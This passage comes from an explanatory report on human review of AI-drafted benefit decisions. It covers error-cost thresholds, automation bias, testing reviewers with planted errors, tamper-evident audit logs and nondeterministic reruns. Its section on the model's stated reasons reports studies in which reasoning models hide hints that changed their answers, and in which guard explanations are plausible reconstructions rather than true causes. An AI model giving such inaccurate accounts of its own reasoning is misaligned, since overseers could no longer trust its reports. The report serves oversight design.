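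Colorado's act gives a right to human review only after an adverse outcome, on request and "to the extent commercially reasonable". But the reviewer must be trained and have the authority to override the decision, must consider the available primary evidence, and must not default to the system's output. Crenshaw objects that the state's draft rules on review are too prescriptive, because the statute requires "only" a trained person with authority to override, but he leaves out the act's other two requirements.

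A right to review is of little use to someone who can't find out how to request it. The Colorado Department of Law's August draft, *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), proposed that the notice of an adverse outcome include a clearly labelled link, along with a postal address or toll-free number, and that people be able to submit a request at any time of day. The state has since revised the draft. Only the attorney general can enforce Colorado's AI act, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation (Levi and Ghaemmaghami, *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act*, 2026). An applicant who is denied a review cannot sue under the act.

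Vought's memo requires US federal agencies to make human review "timely" but sets no deadline. Agencies may adapt an existing appeals process, which should not burden the person appealing unnecessarily. According to a footnote, the memo creates no rights for the public, so a refused applicant would have to rely on other law to enforce a review. The memo also calls for periodic human review of each system where feasible, and reviewing a random sample of cases is a natural way to do this.

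### Setting the threshold by the cost of an error

Under the law, the agency chooses the score at which a check sends a draft to a human reviewer. A threshold based on the consequences of a mistake is better than one set to fill the reviewers' day. If the agency sent them the 120 highest-scoring drafts each day, the same draft could be reviewed on a quiet day and sent out unreviewed on a busy one.

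Suppose a draft has probability *p* of being wrong, reviewers correct a share *c* of such errors, each error costs *L* and a review costs *R*. A review is worth its cost when *pcL* > *R*, or equivalently when *p* > *R*/(*cL*).

At £40 an hour, a 12-minute review costs £8. If a wrongful refusal costs £2,000 on average and reviewers correct 80% of errors, a refusal is worth reviewing when the probability that it is wrong exceeds 8/(0.8 × 2,000), or 0.5%. If a wrongful approval costs £200 before someone notices it, the threshold for approvals is 5%. If holding an approval for review also delays the payment, at a cost of £10 to the household, the full cost of the review is £18 and the threshold for approvals rises to about 11%.

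About 5% of the agency's drafts are wrong in this example. Unless refusals are far more reliable than other drafts, nearly all of them will have a chance of error above the 0.5% threshold. The calculation therefore supports the rule that a caseworker reads every refusal, at least with these costs.

The result depends heavily on whose losses the agency counts. As with the British limits on overpayments, an agency that counted only losses to its own budget would review approvals and let refusals through unreviewed. *L* should include the arrears, the risk of eviction and the work of correcting the mistake. Some of these have no obvious price, and the official who approves the threshold should record the figures used.

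If reviewers correct only half of the errors, the formula's thresholds rise to 0.8% for refusals and, before counting delay, 8% for approvals, so fewer cases seem worth reviewing. Improving the reviews is usually better than reviewing fewer cases.

The agency can treat a check's suspicion score as a probability only after calibrating it. A score of 0.05 means a 5% chance of error only if about 5% of drafts with that score turn out to be wrong. To test this, the agency needs correctly labelled drafts from the whole range of scores. The flagged queue contains only high-scoring drafts, so the low-scoring ones have to come from the random sample.

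Abstentions and letters in under-tested languages already go to a human reviewer, whatever their score. Files with an eviction date in the next few weeks should too, because there may be no time to correct a mistake.

### When the queue is full

Six reviewers spending 12 minutes on each case can handle 180 cases a day, 22 more than the usual 158. If one is ill, capacity drops to 150 and the queue grows by 8 cases a day.

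A faulty scanner or a new model can cause a much larger backlog. Suppose flags double to 240 a day for a week. With the sample, the reviewers receive 278 cases a day and finish 180, so after five days 490 households are waiting. Once engineers fix the fault, the team has room for only 22 extra cases a day, so clearing the backlog takes more than four weeks.

Managers under this pressure may be tempted to shorten the queue. Reviewing all 278 cases each day would leave less than eight minutes for each. Raising the threshold would release drafts that the agency had judged too risky the week before. Dropping the sample would save nearly eight hours a day, but the agency would lose its only estimate of missed errors when a fault had made that estimate most valuable.

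Training other staff in advance is safer, because they can join the reviewers when the queue passes a set length, say 200 cases. Software can put the cases where delay would do the most harm first, such as those with an eviction date, as long as any case still waiting on day 10 moves to the front. If one check has caused the surge, engineers can look for the fault while that check's flags remain binding. A manager who wants to change a threshold should need approval from the official who set it.

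The agency also has to decide what happens when a case reaches its deadline before anyone has read it. Many workflow systems apply a default when a task expires. With automatic refusal, applicants would lose out because of the agency's delay, especially those with the most complicated files. Automatic approval would mean paying ineligible people, some of whom would later have to return the money, and people could exploit it by learning to trigger flags and flood the queue. Under the ICO's draft test, either outcome would be a solely automated decision, even though the system had sent the case to a person.

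A case that passes its review deadline should stay undecided. Software can alert a senior caseworker, tell the applicant that the decision is late and explain how to complain. If the law allows a provisional payment while the applicant waits, a caseworker can authorise one without deciding the claim. Before launch, engineers should put test cases with past deadlines into the queue, switch off the reviewers' accounts and confirm that no decision letter or payment leaves the system.

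## Making human review catch errors

The agency's plans so far assume that reviewers correct 80% of flagged errors. In experiments, people who received wrong advice from a computer often did much worse than that.

### The case for review and the case against

A caseworker can do things that none of the agency's automated checks can, such as phoning the warehouse to ask whether the applicant works there, noticing that a landlord's letter mentions a wheelchair, or judging whether a rent is reasonable. She can also be held accountable for the decision. Lawmakers who require human review hope to combine a computer's consistency with a person's judgement about the individual case.

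*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examined 41 such policies and found two flaws. The first is that people mostly cannot provide the required oversight, because they are bad at telling good algorithmic advice from bad. For example, police in London judged a live facial recognition system's matches correct three times as often as they were. Judges in several parts of the US made the opposite mistake, often detaining defendants despite recommendations to release them.

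The second flaw, which follows from the first, is that relying on a person to catch mistakes lets an agency adopt a faulty system with less scrutiny and blame that person when something goes wrong. Austria's public employment service praised its algorithm as objective and precise, but defended it against critics as a mere "second opinion" that staff would review. Kémy Adé's refusal letter included a similar reassurance that an officer had verified the generated content.

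Mistaken overrides matter because most drafts are right. Suppose 40 of the agency's 500 daily refusals are wrong. Reviewers who correct 60% of them fix 24 errors. If they also overturn 5% of the 460 correct refusals, they create 23 new errors, and the number of wrong decisions falls only from 40 to 39. On the costs assumed earlier (£2,000 for a wrongful refusal and £200 for a wrongful approval), the review is still worthwhile because it prevents £48,000 of harm and causes £4,600. However, when judges wrongly override a recommendation to release someone, they cause the greater harm, which falls on the person detained.

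Green does not want algorithms to decide alone. He proposes that before an agency uses one, it must justify the use in writing, with evidence that the planned human review works, and the public must approve that justification.

### A hotline where review worked

The best reply to Green is evidence that reviewers can catch a computer's mistakes in real work. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. Starting in August 2016, software showed them a risk score from 1 to 20. A technical fault made some scores wrong, and the researchers later compared these with the scores staff should have seen.

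Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, staff investigated almost 60% of those whose score was too low and about 30% of the rest. They seem to have chosen well, since social workers opened a case for more than half of the investigated families whose score had been too low, compared with 15% of the other investigated families in that range. Staff needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate reports that the software put in the highest-risk group. They still declined to investigate 34% of these reports, and 43% of those that the software put there by mistake.

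The researchers suggest that staff succeeded partly because they could still hear the call and open the county's records, so they had the right information even when the software had used the wrong figures. Staff had also learned to make these decisions before the software existed. New staff who have always worked with a score might do less well.

The evidence has limits. Most of the wrong scores were close to the right ones, and staff were much better at noticing scores that were too low than scores that were too high. The "right" score was also only the model's own estimate of risk.

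The type of task may explain some of the disagreement with Green. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that researchers have mostly found people rejecting good advice in forecasting tasks, such as predicting whether a defendant will return to court. Over-reliance appears more in diagnostic tasks, where a person could in principle find the answer. Checking a wage against a payslip is a diagnostic task, so the housing agency should worry most about reviewers who agree too easily.

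Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, accept that human oversight fails easily and ask what would make it work. Reviewers must have the relevant information, notice it and interpret it correctly. They also need the authority and skill to intervene, and an intervention that is practical in the time available. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) cites a similar list that adds self-control and the right intentions, because a reviewer may be too tired to look closely or see no reason to. Green's critique is decisive against a rule that merely requires a signature, but weaker against a review process that meets these conditions and has passed a test, since a passed test is close to the evidence he asks agencies to produce.

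### What people do with wrong advice

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. A reviewer makes an error of commission by following wrong advice, such as refusing the bakery worker because of invented wages. She makes an error of omission by missing something the computer did not point out, such as a disability left out of the summary.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were right, which built trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones, who did better but still got most of these cases wrong.

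People do not always defer so readily. *Black Box Warning* cites a study in which clinicians accepted a computer's wrong diagnosis of an irregular heartbeat in a quarter of cases. The agency therefore cannot assume that its reviewers will catch errors as often as people in another profession do.

In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues tested LLM-assisted hiring with 528 people recruited online, who completed 1,526 usable screening tasks. In each task, participants had four minutes to read five résumés and pick three candidates. Two of the four qualified candidates were white, and the other two were both Black, both Asian or both Hispanic. Without AI advice, or with neutral advice, participants did not significantly favour either group. When the simulated AI recommended only one group, they favoured that group about 85% to 91% of the time. When the AI's bias was milder and modelled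 on real LLMs, their choices did not differ significantly from its recommendations. Even participants who rated the recommendations as poor shifted towards them.

However, the qualified candidates were about equally good, and participants had to pick more from one group than the other. They could therefore use the advice as a tie-breaker without ignoring contrary evidence. The experiment shows how a model's bias can pass through a human reviewer, but it does not show that a caseworker would accept a wage that no payslip supports.

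Two recent trials tested physicians on cases where the AI's advice could be plainly wrong. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* summarises one in which 44 physicians diagnosed six fictitious patients and could consult ChatGPT. One randomly assigned group saw error-free suggestions, and the other saw some with deliberate, clinically significant errors. About 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, and the group exposed to the errors scored significantly lower. All 44 had completed a 20-hour course on AI, which did not fully protect them. The trial had no untrained group, so it cannot show whether the course reduced the harm.

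Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) then tested a remedy in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. They gave 72 physicians with AI training six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained deliberate errors. Half of the physicians, chosen at random, also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a red, amber or green light with a numeric rating averaged from three LLMs of different families. Reviewers graded the physicians' reasoning without knowing who had seen these cues. The physicians who had seen them scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial tested both cues together, so the gain may come mostly from one of them.

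Good advice can also improve decisions. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, an LLM's lists of possible diagnoses helped less experienced physicians but not specialists. Biased lists removed much of the benefit. Whether a draft is good or bad may likewise matter most for the agency's newest caseworkers.

### What Article 14 asks of overseers

The EU AI Act tries to build the conditions for good oversight into the product. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, the consolidated text of July 2026, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people assigned to this work must be able to:

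- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for anomalies and unexpected performance;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- stop the system safely, through a "stop" button or a similar procedure.

For the housing agency, these duties start in December 2027. The software, as well as the staff handbook, has to let caseworkers override a refusal. If accepting a refusal takes one click but changing it takes a form, two managers and half an hour, a caseworker who is allowed to override it has a strong reason not to.

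The duty about automation bias requires only awareness. The physicians who had taken a 20-hour course had ample opportunity to learn about the bias, but wrong advice still lowered their scores. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue in *Automation bias in the AI Act* that the law's focus on providers does not adequately address how the system's design and the setting in which people use it also cause the bias. The agency's model supplier can put a warning on the screen, but the agency decides whether a caseworker has two minutes or twelve for each file.

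Article 14 also does not require anyone to measure how many errors overseers catch. *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*, an article in The Parliament Magazine, called for such tests while the Act was still a proposal. Article 14 requires a second reviewer only for remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition, and not for decisions such as refusing a benefit. At least two competent people must separately confirm a biometric match, but national or EU law can lift this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

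### Designing the review screen

*Confirmation bias* (2025) concludes from two studies of human judges that it is difficult to help someone judge a system that is usually right. Some designs have better evidence than others.

Asking reviewers to decide before they see the AI's answer is among the best-supported measures. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) calls this a cognitive forcing function and cites evidence that it reduces over-reliance. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, 185 medical students ranked possible diagnoses before and after consulting a chatbot, and their accuracy rose. But no group saw the chatbot's answer first, so the improvement can't be attributed to the order.

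The agency can enforce this order with software. A caseworker opens the bakery worker's payslips and enters a weekly income of £206.25 and a provisional decision. The software shows her the draft, with its income of £386.25, only after she has entered both, and it highlights the difference. It also locks her first entry. The drawback is that this takes more effort, and people rate interfaces of this kind less favourably than less demanding ones, according to *Usable Is Not Enough* (2026). The agency could start with refusals, where a mistake does the most harm.

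Showing a passage from the file beside each claim should also help, because explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with doing the whole task alone, as *Trusting the Tool* notes. A highlighted line on a payslip, for example, takes seconds to check. That this would help with benefit letters is an inference from related experiments, which did not test them. The screen should show the original page rather than extracted text. It should also list the pages the draft never cites, or the reviewer could check every claim and still miss a doctor's letter that the draft left out.

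A reviewer who sees only the finished letter has little information for finding errors. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) describes an extreme case from programming, in which an LLM agent received feedback from people who saw only the output of its code. The agent fully completed none of its tasks, because the same visible fault can have many causes in the code.

Showing reviewers a model's written explanation is riskier than showing them its sources. Green cites experiments in which explanations made people trust wrong recommendations more, and others in which people trusted explanations that had nothing to do with how the algorithm worked. An LLM can write "The applicant's two jobs put her above the limit" just as fluently when one of the jobs is invented. Allegheny County's software gave no explanation, and De-Arteaga and colleagues think an explanation might have exposed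 the fault but might also have discouraged staff from opening the records. The agency should show the evidence and leave out the model's argument for its recommendation, at least until the caseworker has recorded her own view.

The traffic-light trial supports showing uncertainty, but a green light on a wrong draft could do harm. Three LLMs that read the same bad scan may all rate the draft highly. A specific warning such as "No payslip shows this wage" is probably safer than an overall score, because the reviewer can check the warning.

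The evidence for requiring reviewers to give reasons is indirect. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research in which people who had to account for their decisions showed less automation bias. If the agency asks for reasons only when a caseworker overrides the model, agreeing becomes the quickest way to finish a case. It should ask for a short reason either way and record it in the audit trail. The reason should be tied to the file, for instance by having the caseworker select the payslip that supports the income.

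A second reviewer, like a second automated check, adds less if both tend to miss the same errors. Two people who each catch 60% of errors independently would together catch 84%. If the second sees the first one's signature and finds only a quarter of what the first missed, together they would catch 70%. When Gaube and colleagues applied their framework to hiring, they found a risk that each of two official overseers would leave the responsibility to the other. The second reviewer should therefore decide without seeing the first decision, and the agency might reserve second reviews for cases that could end in eviction.

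Training alone is the weakest remedy. Green cites evidence that automation bias persists after training and after explicit instructions to verify the computer's output. Wilson and colleagues found that people who first took a test of unconscious racial associations tended to choose up to 13% more candidates who did not fit the stereotype, but none of the detailed comparisons was statistically significant. Practice deciding real cases without the model looks more promising, given the experience of the hotline staff. Every caseworker should regularly decide some cases this way so that the skill does not fade.

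Time limits can undo these measures. Participants in the résumé experiment had about a minute per qualified candidate, and De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research suggesting that time pressure and complex tasks may increase over-reliance. The agency would do better to base the number of cases per day on a trial that measures how many errors people find at different speeds than to set a minimum time for each file, because a caseworker can leave a file open while she reads her email.

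### Planting known errors

The agency can measure a reviewer's catch rate by giving her drafts it knows are wrong. Airports do this with baggage screeners. Software inserts images of weapons and other banned items into X-rays of real bags and records whether the screener notices.

To make a planted case, the agency should copy a closed file whose correct outcome experienced caseworkers have agreed on, replace the personal details with invented ones, and add an error to the draft. The case looks like any other in the queue, but the release step identifies it by its number and blocks its letter and payment. The agency should never plant an error in a live applicant's file, because if the reviewer missed it, the applicant would be wrongly refused. Staff should know that planted cases exist, but not which ones they are.

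Suppose a reviewer receives 20 planted errors in a month and finds 12. Her catch rate is 60%, but with so few cases the 95% confidence interval runs from about 39% to 78%, so a colleague who finds 15 of 20 may be no better. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* recommends pooling data for this reason, and using a large set of test items that represent what screeners need to find.

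If the agency's 20 reviewers each receive one planted case a day, they see 400 in a month of 20 working days. That takes four hours of review time a day, enough to require a twenty-first reviewer. Pooled results can show which errors people miss, as in this invented example:

| Planted error | Found | Catch rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong amount of rent | 82 of 100 | 82% | 73–88% |
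| Invented job | 74 of 100 | 74% | 65–82% |
| Letter from another tenant's file | 55 of 100 | 55% | 45–64% |
| Disability missing from the summary | 29 of 100 | 29% | 21–39% |
| All | 240 of 400 | 60% | 55–65% |

The overall catch rate depends on the mix of errors the agency planted. If half of the model's real mistakes are omissions and the other three kinds are equally common, reviewers would catch only about 50% of real mistakes. The agency should therefore plant its own model's errors in roughly the proportions in which they occur. The intervals are slightly too narrow because the 20 reviewers differ in skill and each contributes several cases.

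Reviewers must not be able to recognise the test cases. If every planted error involves a warehouse job, they will soon look for warehouse jobs. Planting errors may also make real ones easier to find, since airport screeners miss a larger share of banned items when those items are rare. In that case, the measured detection rate applies only while the agency keeps planting errors.

As with an automated check, a catch rate means little without a false-alarm rate. The agency can measure this by also planting correct drafts. Signal detection theory then separates a reviewer's ability to tell good drafts from bad (*d′*) from her readiness to object (*c*). If *H* is the share of bad drafts she rejects, *F* is the share of good drafts she rejects, and *z* converts each share into its position on a standard bell curve:

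*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −½[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

A reviewer who rejects 60% of bad drafts and 5% of good ones has a *d′* of about 1.9 and a *c* of 0.7. A second reviewer, who rejects 89% of bad drafts and 26% of good ones, has almost the same *d′*, so she is no better at spotting errors, but her *c* of −0.3 means she needs less evidence before she objects. More practice with payslips might help either of them. Telling the first reviewer to be stricter would mostly replace missed errors with false alarms. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) uses this method to show that the way an AI system presents its advice can shift a person's threshold while accuracy looks the same. Subject expertise did not prevent the shift.

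### Why an override rate proves nothing

Agencies often cite the share of recommendations that staff reject as evidence of real review. Three invented reviewers show why this is a mistake. Each reads 100 drafts, of which 10 are wrong, and overrides 10:

| | Wrong drafts overridden | Correct drafts overridden | Override rate | Wrong decisions afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A | 10 | 0 | 10% | 0 |
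| Reviewer B | 5 | 5 | 10% | 10 |
| Reviewer C | 0 | 10 | 10% | 20 |

Reviewer A removes every error, Reviewer B leaves the number of errors unchanged, and Reviewer C doubles it. A low override rate is just as ambiguous. If staff override 1% of recommendations, the model may be right 99% of the time, or staff may be accepting almost everything it writes. *Autonomous Research Agents* makes the same point about any record that contains only "accept" or "reject", where genuine approval and rubber-stamping look identical.

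A target for overrides would make matters worse. Green reports that several policy documents treat review as meaningful only if people disagree with the algorithm often enough. A caseworker who is two overrides short of a target can meet it by changing two harmless-looking drafts. The override rate is still useful as a warning sign. If it suddenly falls from 8% to 2%, someone should find out whether the model has improved or the reviewers have stopped checking, which they can do by planting errors in the drafts.

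### Fatigue, pressure and blame

People are poor at watching for rare problems over long periods. The EU lets airport screeners inspect X-ray images for only 20 minutes at a time, although *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* notes that researchers know little about how performance changes over a session. CASRA (2018), a Swiss research centre for airport security, describes a study in which detection began to fall after ten minutes under a high workload, then fell faster as the shift went on.

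Reading a housing file is slower and more varied than watching bags, so the agency should test the 20-minute limit before adopting it. It can compare the share of planted errors that caseworkers catch in the morning and in the afternoon. With 200 planted errors in each period, a fall from 65% to 55% would be just large enough to distinguish from chance. If caseworkers do catch fewer errors in the afternoon, they could review files in the morning and do other work after lunch.

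Pressure to agree can come from managers as well as from the model. Gaube and colleagues warn about productivity targets that reward people for accepting AI output quickly. If the agency counts completed cases and an override takes 20 minutes longer than an approval, careful reviewers will look slow. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) therefore treats oversight as a matter of organisational design first and interface design second. The agency can give extra time credit for overrides and let a caseworker return a file as "unable to verify" without harming her record.

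Reviewers can also be held responsible for failures they had no real chance to prevent. According to The Parliament Magazine, the self-driving car that killed Elaine Herzberg in 2018 had been driving itself for almost 20 minutes when it alerted its operator to take over, 0.2 seconds before the collision. A caseworker with two minutes to review a 14-page file is in a similar position, although her signature suggests she had control.

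The official who sets the caseload and approves the review screen should be accountable for the share of errors that reviewers catch, and a caseworker for how she used the time and information she had. When a caseworker misses a wrongful refusal, the agency can plant the same file among the cases of ten other reviewers. If eight of them also miss the error, disciplining the first caseworker would not protect applicants, and the agency needs to change the screen, the caseload or the model.

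## Keeping an audit trail

To judge whether a caseworker or her caseload was to blame for a missed error, an investigator needs to know what her screen showed, which pages she opened and how long she had. People are unlikely to remember these details six months later, so the agency needs an audit trail, which is a protected, time-ordered record that lets an investigator reconstruct a decision.

### What an investigator needs to know

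*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes a hypothetical bank whose chatbot steers a customer towards an unsuitable mortgage. The bank has plenty of data, but its records of the model version, prompt template and approvals are scattered across separate systems and email threads. The paper proposes a single log that links technical events, such as a new model version, to human decisions, such as who approved it and on what conditions.

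The housing agency's log should let an investigator find out:

- what the model read, including the prompt and any rules that software retrieved for it;
- what it wrote, including drafts that never left the building;
- which checks ran, with their versions, scores and thresholds;
- who changed or approved anything, and why;
- what the applicant received, and when.

The log should include blocked drafts because a letter that passed on the third attempt deserves more suspicion than one that passed on the first. The agency also has to keep a copy of the letter it sent, since a template can change the text after a caseworker signs.

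### One refused claim, field by field

A hypothetical man who works in a supermarket applies for housing benefit. The income limit for his household is £350 a week, and the agency refuses him. The log contains the following:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Case | Number 20417, received 9 March, 10:02 |
| Documents | 12 pages, each with its own digital fingerprint |
| Retrieved rules | Income rules, edition of 1 January, sections 3 and 7 |
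| Payslip reader | Version 3.2: £680.00 (page 4) and £804.80 (page 5), each for two weeks |
| Model | Supplier's exact version name and all settings |
| Prompt | Version 41, full text |
| Draft 1 | Full text, with a weekly income of £742.40 |
| Income rule | Version 12: blocked, because the payslips give £371.20 |
| Draft 2 | Full text, with a weekly income of £371.20; recommends refusal |
| Language check | Version 7: score 0.02, threshold 0.40, passed |
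| Grounding check | Version 15: score 0.06, threshold 0.15, passed |
| Routing | Human review, because the draft is a refusal |
| Reviewer | Staff number from the login system, with authority over refusals |
| Review | Opened pages 4 and 5, entered £371.20 before seeing the draft, took 4 minutes |
| Reviewer's reason | Income above £350, with pages 4 and 5 selected as evidence |
| Release | Sent letter matches signed letter; posted 9 March, 16:40 |

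In the first draft, the model treated two weeks' pay as one week's. The log records each score with the threshold used at the time, because a score of 0.06 is hard to interpret if someone has since changed the threshold. It also needs the model's exact version name, because a supplier can change which model a general name such as "latest" refers to.

Software should write each entry as the event happens, because someone could tidy up a summary compiled at the end of the day.

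Many logs record the software's activity in detail but include little about the people overseeing it. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logging inputs, outputs, versions and errors is not enough, because many serious failures come from confusion over who was supposed to check what. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, asks for a named reviewer, the reviewer's authority, the event that triggers an intervention, the escalation route and a record of what happened when the system went wrong, rather than the organisational charts that some teams offer as proof of oversight. In the supermarket worker's case, the log must also show that the reviewer entered £371.20 before she saw the draft.

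### Making changes visible

After a complaint, a manager might be tempted to change "4 minutes" to "12 minutes". A hash chain makes such a change detectable. Each entry has a hash, or digital fingerprint, that covers both its own content and the hash of the entry before it:

*h*ₙ = *H*(*h*ₙ₋₁, content of entry *n*)

For example, a toy hash chain starts from an agreed value of 7. It computes each new hash by multiplying the previous hash by 31, adding the number in the new entry and keeping the last three digits.

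| Entry | Calculation | Hash | Hash if the review time becomes 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Weekly income of £371 | 31 × 7 + 371 = 588 | 588 | 588 |
| 2. Review of 4 minutes | 31 × 588 + 4 = 18,232 | 232 | 240 |
| 3. Letter 52 sent | 31 × 232 + 52 = 7,244 | 244 | 492 |

If the manager changes only the review time, the second entry no longer matches its stored hash of 232. If he also replaces 232 with 240, the third entry no longer matches its hash of 244, which was computed from 232. An auditor finds the mismatch by recalculating every hash from the start.

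The toy hash has only 1,000 possible values, so a forger could easily find different content with the same hash. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, for which nobody knows a practical way to do this. *aiAuthZ (2026)*, a design for controlling what AI agents may do, also numbers every entry and converts its content to a standard format before hashing. Without a standard format, "£371.2" and "£371.20" would produce different hashes and trigger a false alarm.

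### What a hash chain does not prove

An intact chain can still contain false entries. If the payslip reader gets a wage wrong, the chain preserves the wrong wage. The log can also be incomplete, because an event that no program recorded leaves no gap in the chain. The agency can look for missing events by comparing the log with a system that does not get its data from the log. If the postal contractor collected 1,996 letters and the log shows 1,990 releases, six letters went out without a recorded release.

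A person with full control of the log can also rebuild it. In the toy example, the manager could store both 240 and 492, and the chain would pass every test. *aiAuthZ* acknowledges that only a copy of the latest hash held elsewhere would reveal the change. The agency can send that hash to an independent timestamping service, which signs it together with the time. If the service holds 244 and the agency's log ends in 492, someone has rewritten the log. Entries made since the last timestamp can still be altered without detection, so a daily timestamp leaves up to a day's decisions unprotected, and an hourly one leaves up to about 250, assuming an eight-hour day.

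The outside copy has to be stored where someone who controls the log's machine can't alter it. *SuperLocalMemory 4.0 (2026)*, a memory system for AI agents, records the chain's length and latest hash in a separate file on the same machine. It describes this file as an integrity aid rather than a remote anchor, since anyone who controls the machine can alter both the log and the file. If the system fails to write the file, it logs the failure and continues. For high-impact decisions, the release step should fail closed and hold the letter until the log has accepted its entry.

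### Why a rerun may not match

If an agency saves storage by keeping only the inputs and runs the model again when someone appeals, the second run may produce a different letter. This can happen even with the temperature set to zero, which makes the software always pick the most probable token.

An LLM can give different outputs for the same request partly because of rounding. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 1.00, 0.004 and 0.004. If it adds from left to right, each small number is lost to rounding and the total is 1.00. If it adds the small numbers first, they make 0.008, and the total rounds to 1.01. An LLM performs a vast number of such additions, and their order can depend on the hardware and on how many other users' requests the server handles in the same batch. *The Token Not Taken (2026)* explains that rounding is therefore only part of the cause. The calculation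 may be perfectly repeatable for a given batch, but a request can land in a different batch each time.

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, ran four small models at temperature zero on 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. In one example, a model gave the next word "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% on one setup. On another, "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%, so the answers differed from that word on. At low precision, one reasoning model's accuracy on a set of contest mathematics problems had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across setups, but only about 1 point on a larger set of mathematics problems. With more precise 32-bit numbers, the variation on the contest problems disappeared.

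Close decisions are the most likely to change when the model is rerun. *Beyond Reproducibility (2026)* found that numerical differences between runs barely affect tokens with probabilities near 0 or 1 but considerably affect those between 0.2 and 0.8. If "approve" and "refuse" were about equally likely, a rerun is especially likely to mislead the person hearing the appeal.

Exact repetition is possible, but it can slow the model down. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft (2026)* describes how the company Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the relevant calculations so that batch size no longer affected them. An 8-billion-parameter model then gave identical output in 1,000 runs, but throughput fell by about 61.5%. Another project, LLM-42, enforces repeatability only for the requests that need it, which for the agency might be refusals. Both methods require control of the server, which an agency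 that rents a model usually lacks. The supplier may also have retired the model by the time of the appeal.

The agency should therefore store the output itself. Reruns are still useful for measuring how stable a recommendation is. If 20 reruns of the supermarket worker's file gave 11 refusals and 9 approvals, the model's original recommendation was close to a coin toss.

### The model's stated reasons

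Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. This text is worth keeping, but it is not reliable evidence of how the model reached its result.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 open reasoning models on 498 multiple-choice questions with added hints, such as a suggestion that a particular answer was right. When a hint changed a model's answer, the reasoning acknowledged the hint between 39.7% and 89.9% of the time, depending on the model. The rate was 53.9% for hints that appealed to the model's tendency to agree with the user. A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers, so an agency that keeps only the final explanation loses most of these acknowledgements.

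These rates depend on how researchers count. Young notes that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave results up to 12.9 percentage points apart. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability? (2025)* objects to the test itself, arguing that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning a hint. That is a fair objection to calling every omission a false account, but an appeals officer still needs to know what affected a decision. If a landlord's letter calls the tenant a liar and the model then recommends refusal, she can't tell whether the letter mattered from reasoning that leaves it out. A better test is to run the file many times with and without the letter and compare the recommendations.

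Guard models raise the same problem. In *REALGUARD*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) built a guard that reasons in internal numbers instead of words. The largest version takes about 57 milliseconds to judge an exchange, compared with 792 for a similar guard that writes out its reasoning first. When an auditor wants an explanation, a second, smaller model takes about 245 milliseconds more to write one from the exchange and the guard's internal numbers.

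An LLM judged 87.73% of these explanations acceptable, and human reviewers agreed with its acceptability judgments on 94.8% of a sample of 386. When the second model was given only the exchange and none of the guard's internal numbers, 83.75% of its explanations were still acceptable. Most acceptable explanations may therefore give plausible reasons for blocking the text without being evidence of why this guard blocked it. Liu and colleagues warn that a useful explanation does not necessarily reflect the real cause, and they give an example of a fluent explanation for a wrong verdict.

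An agency using such a guard could generate an explanation whenever the guard blocks a draft, label the explanation as a reconstruction, and store it with the score. The reason given to the applicant should instead come from the caseworker's recorded reason and the refusal code, whose condition ordinary software has checked.

### What the law requires

*Article 12* of the EU AI Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires high-risk AI systems to be technically able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, monitor the system after its release and oversee its operation. The article lists minimum log contents, such as the start and end of each use and the people who verified the result, only for remote biometric identification. For a benefits system, it requires traceability "appropriate to the intended purpose"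 but doesn't specify which fields to record.

*Article 19*, as reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, requires providers to keep these logs for at least six months. The European Commission's *Article 26* sets the same minimum for deployers, such as the housing agency, in paragraph 6. Both duties cover only logs under the organisation's control, and other laws can change the period. If the supplier runs the model, the agency should secure access to the supplier's logs in the contract. Otherwise, it may meet its legal duty while holding almost no logs. These duties apply to benefits systems from December 2027.

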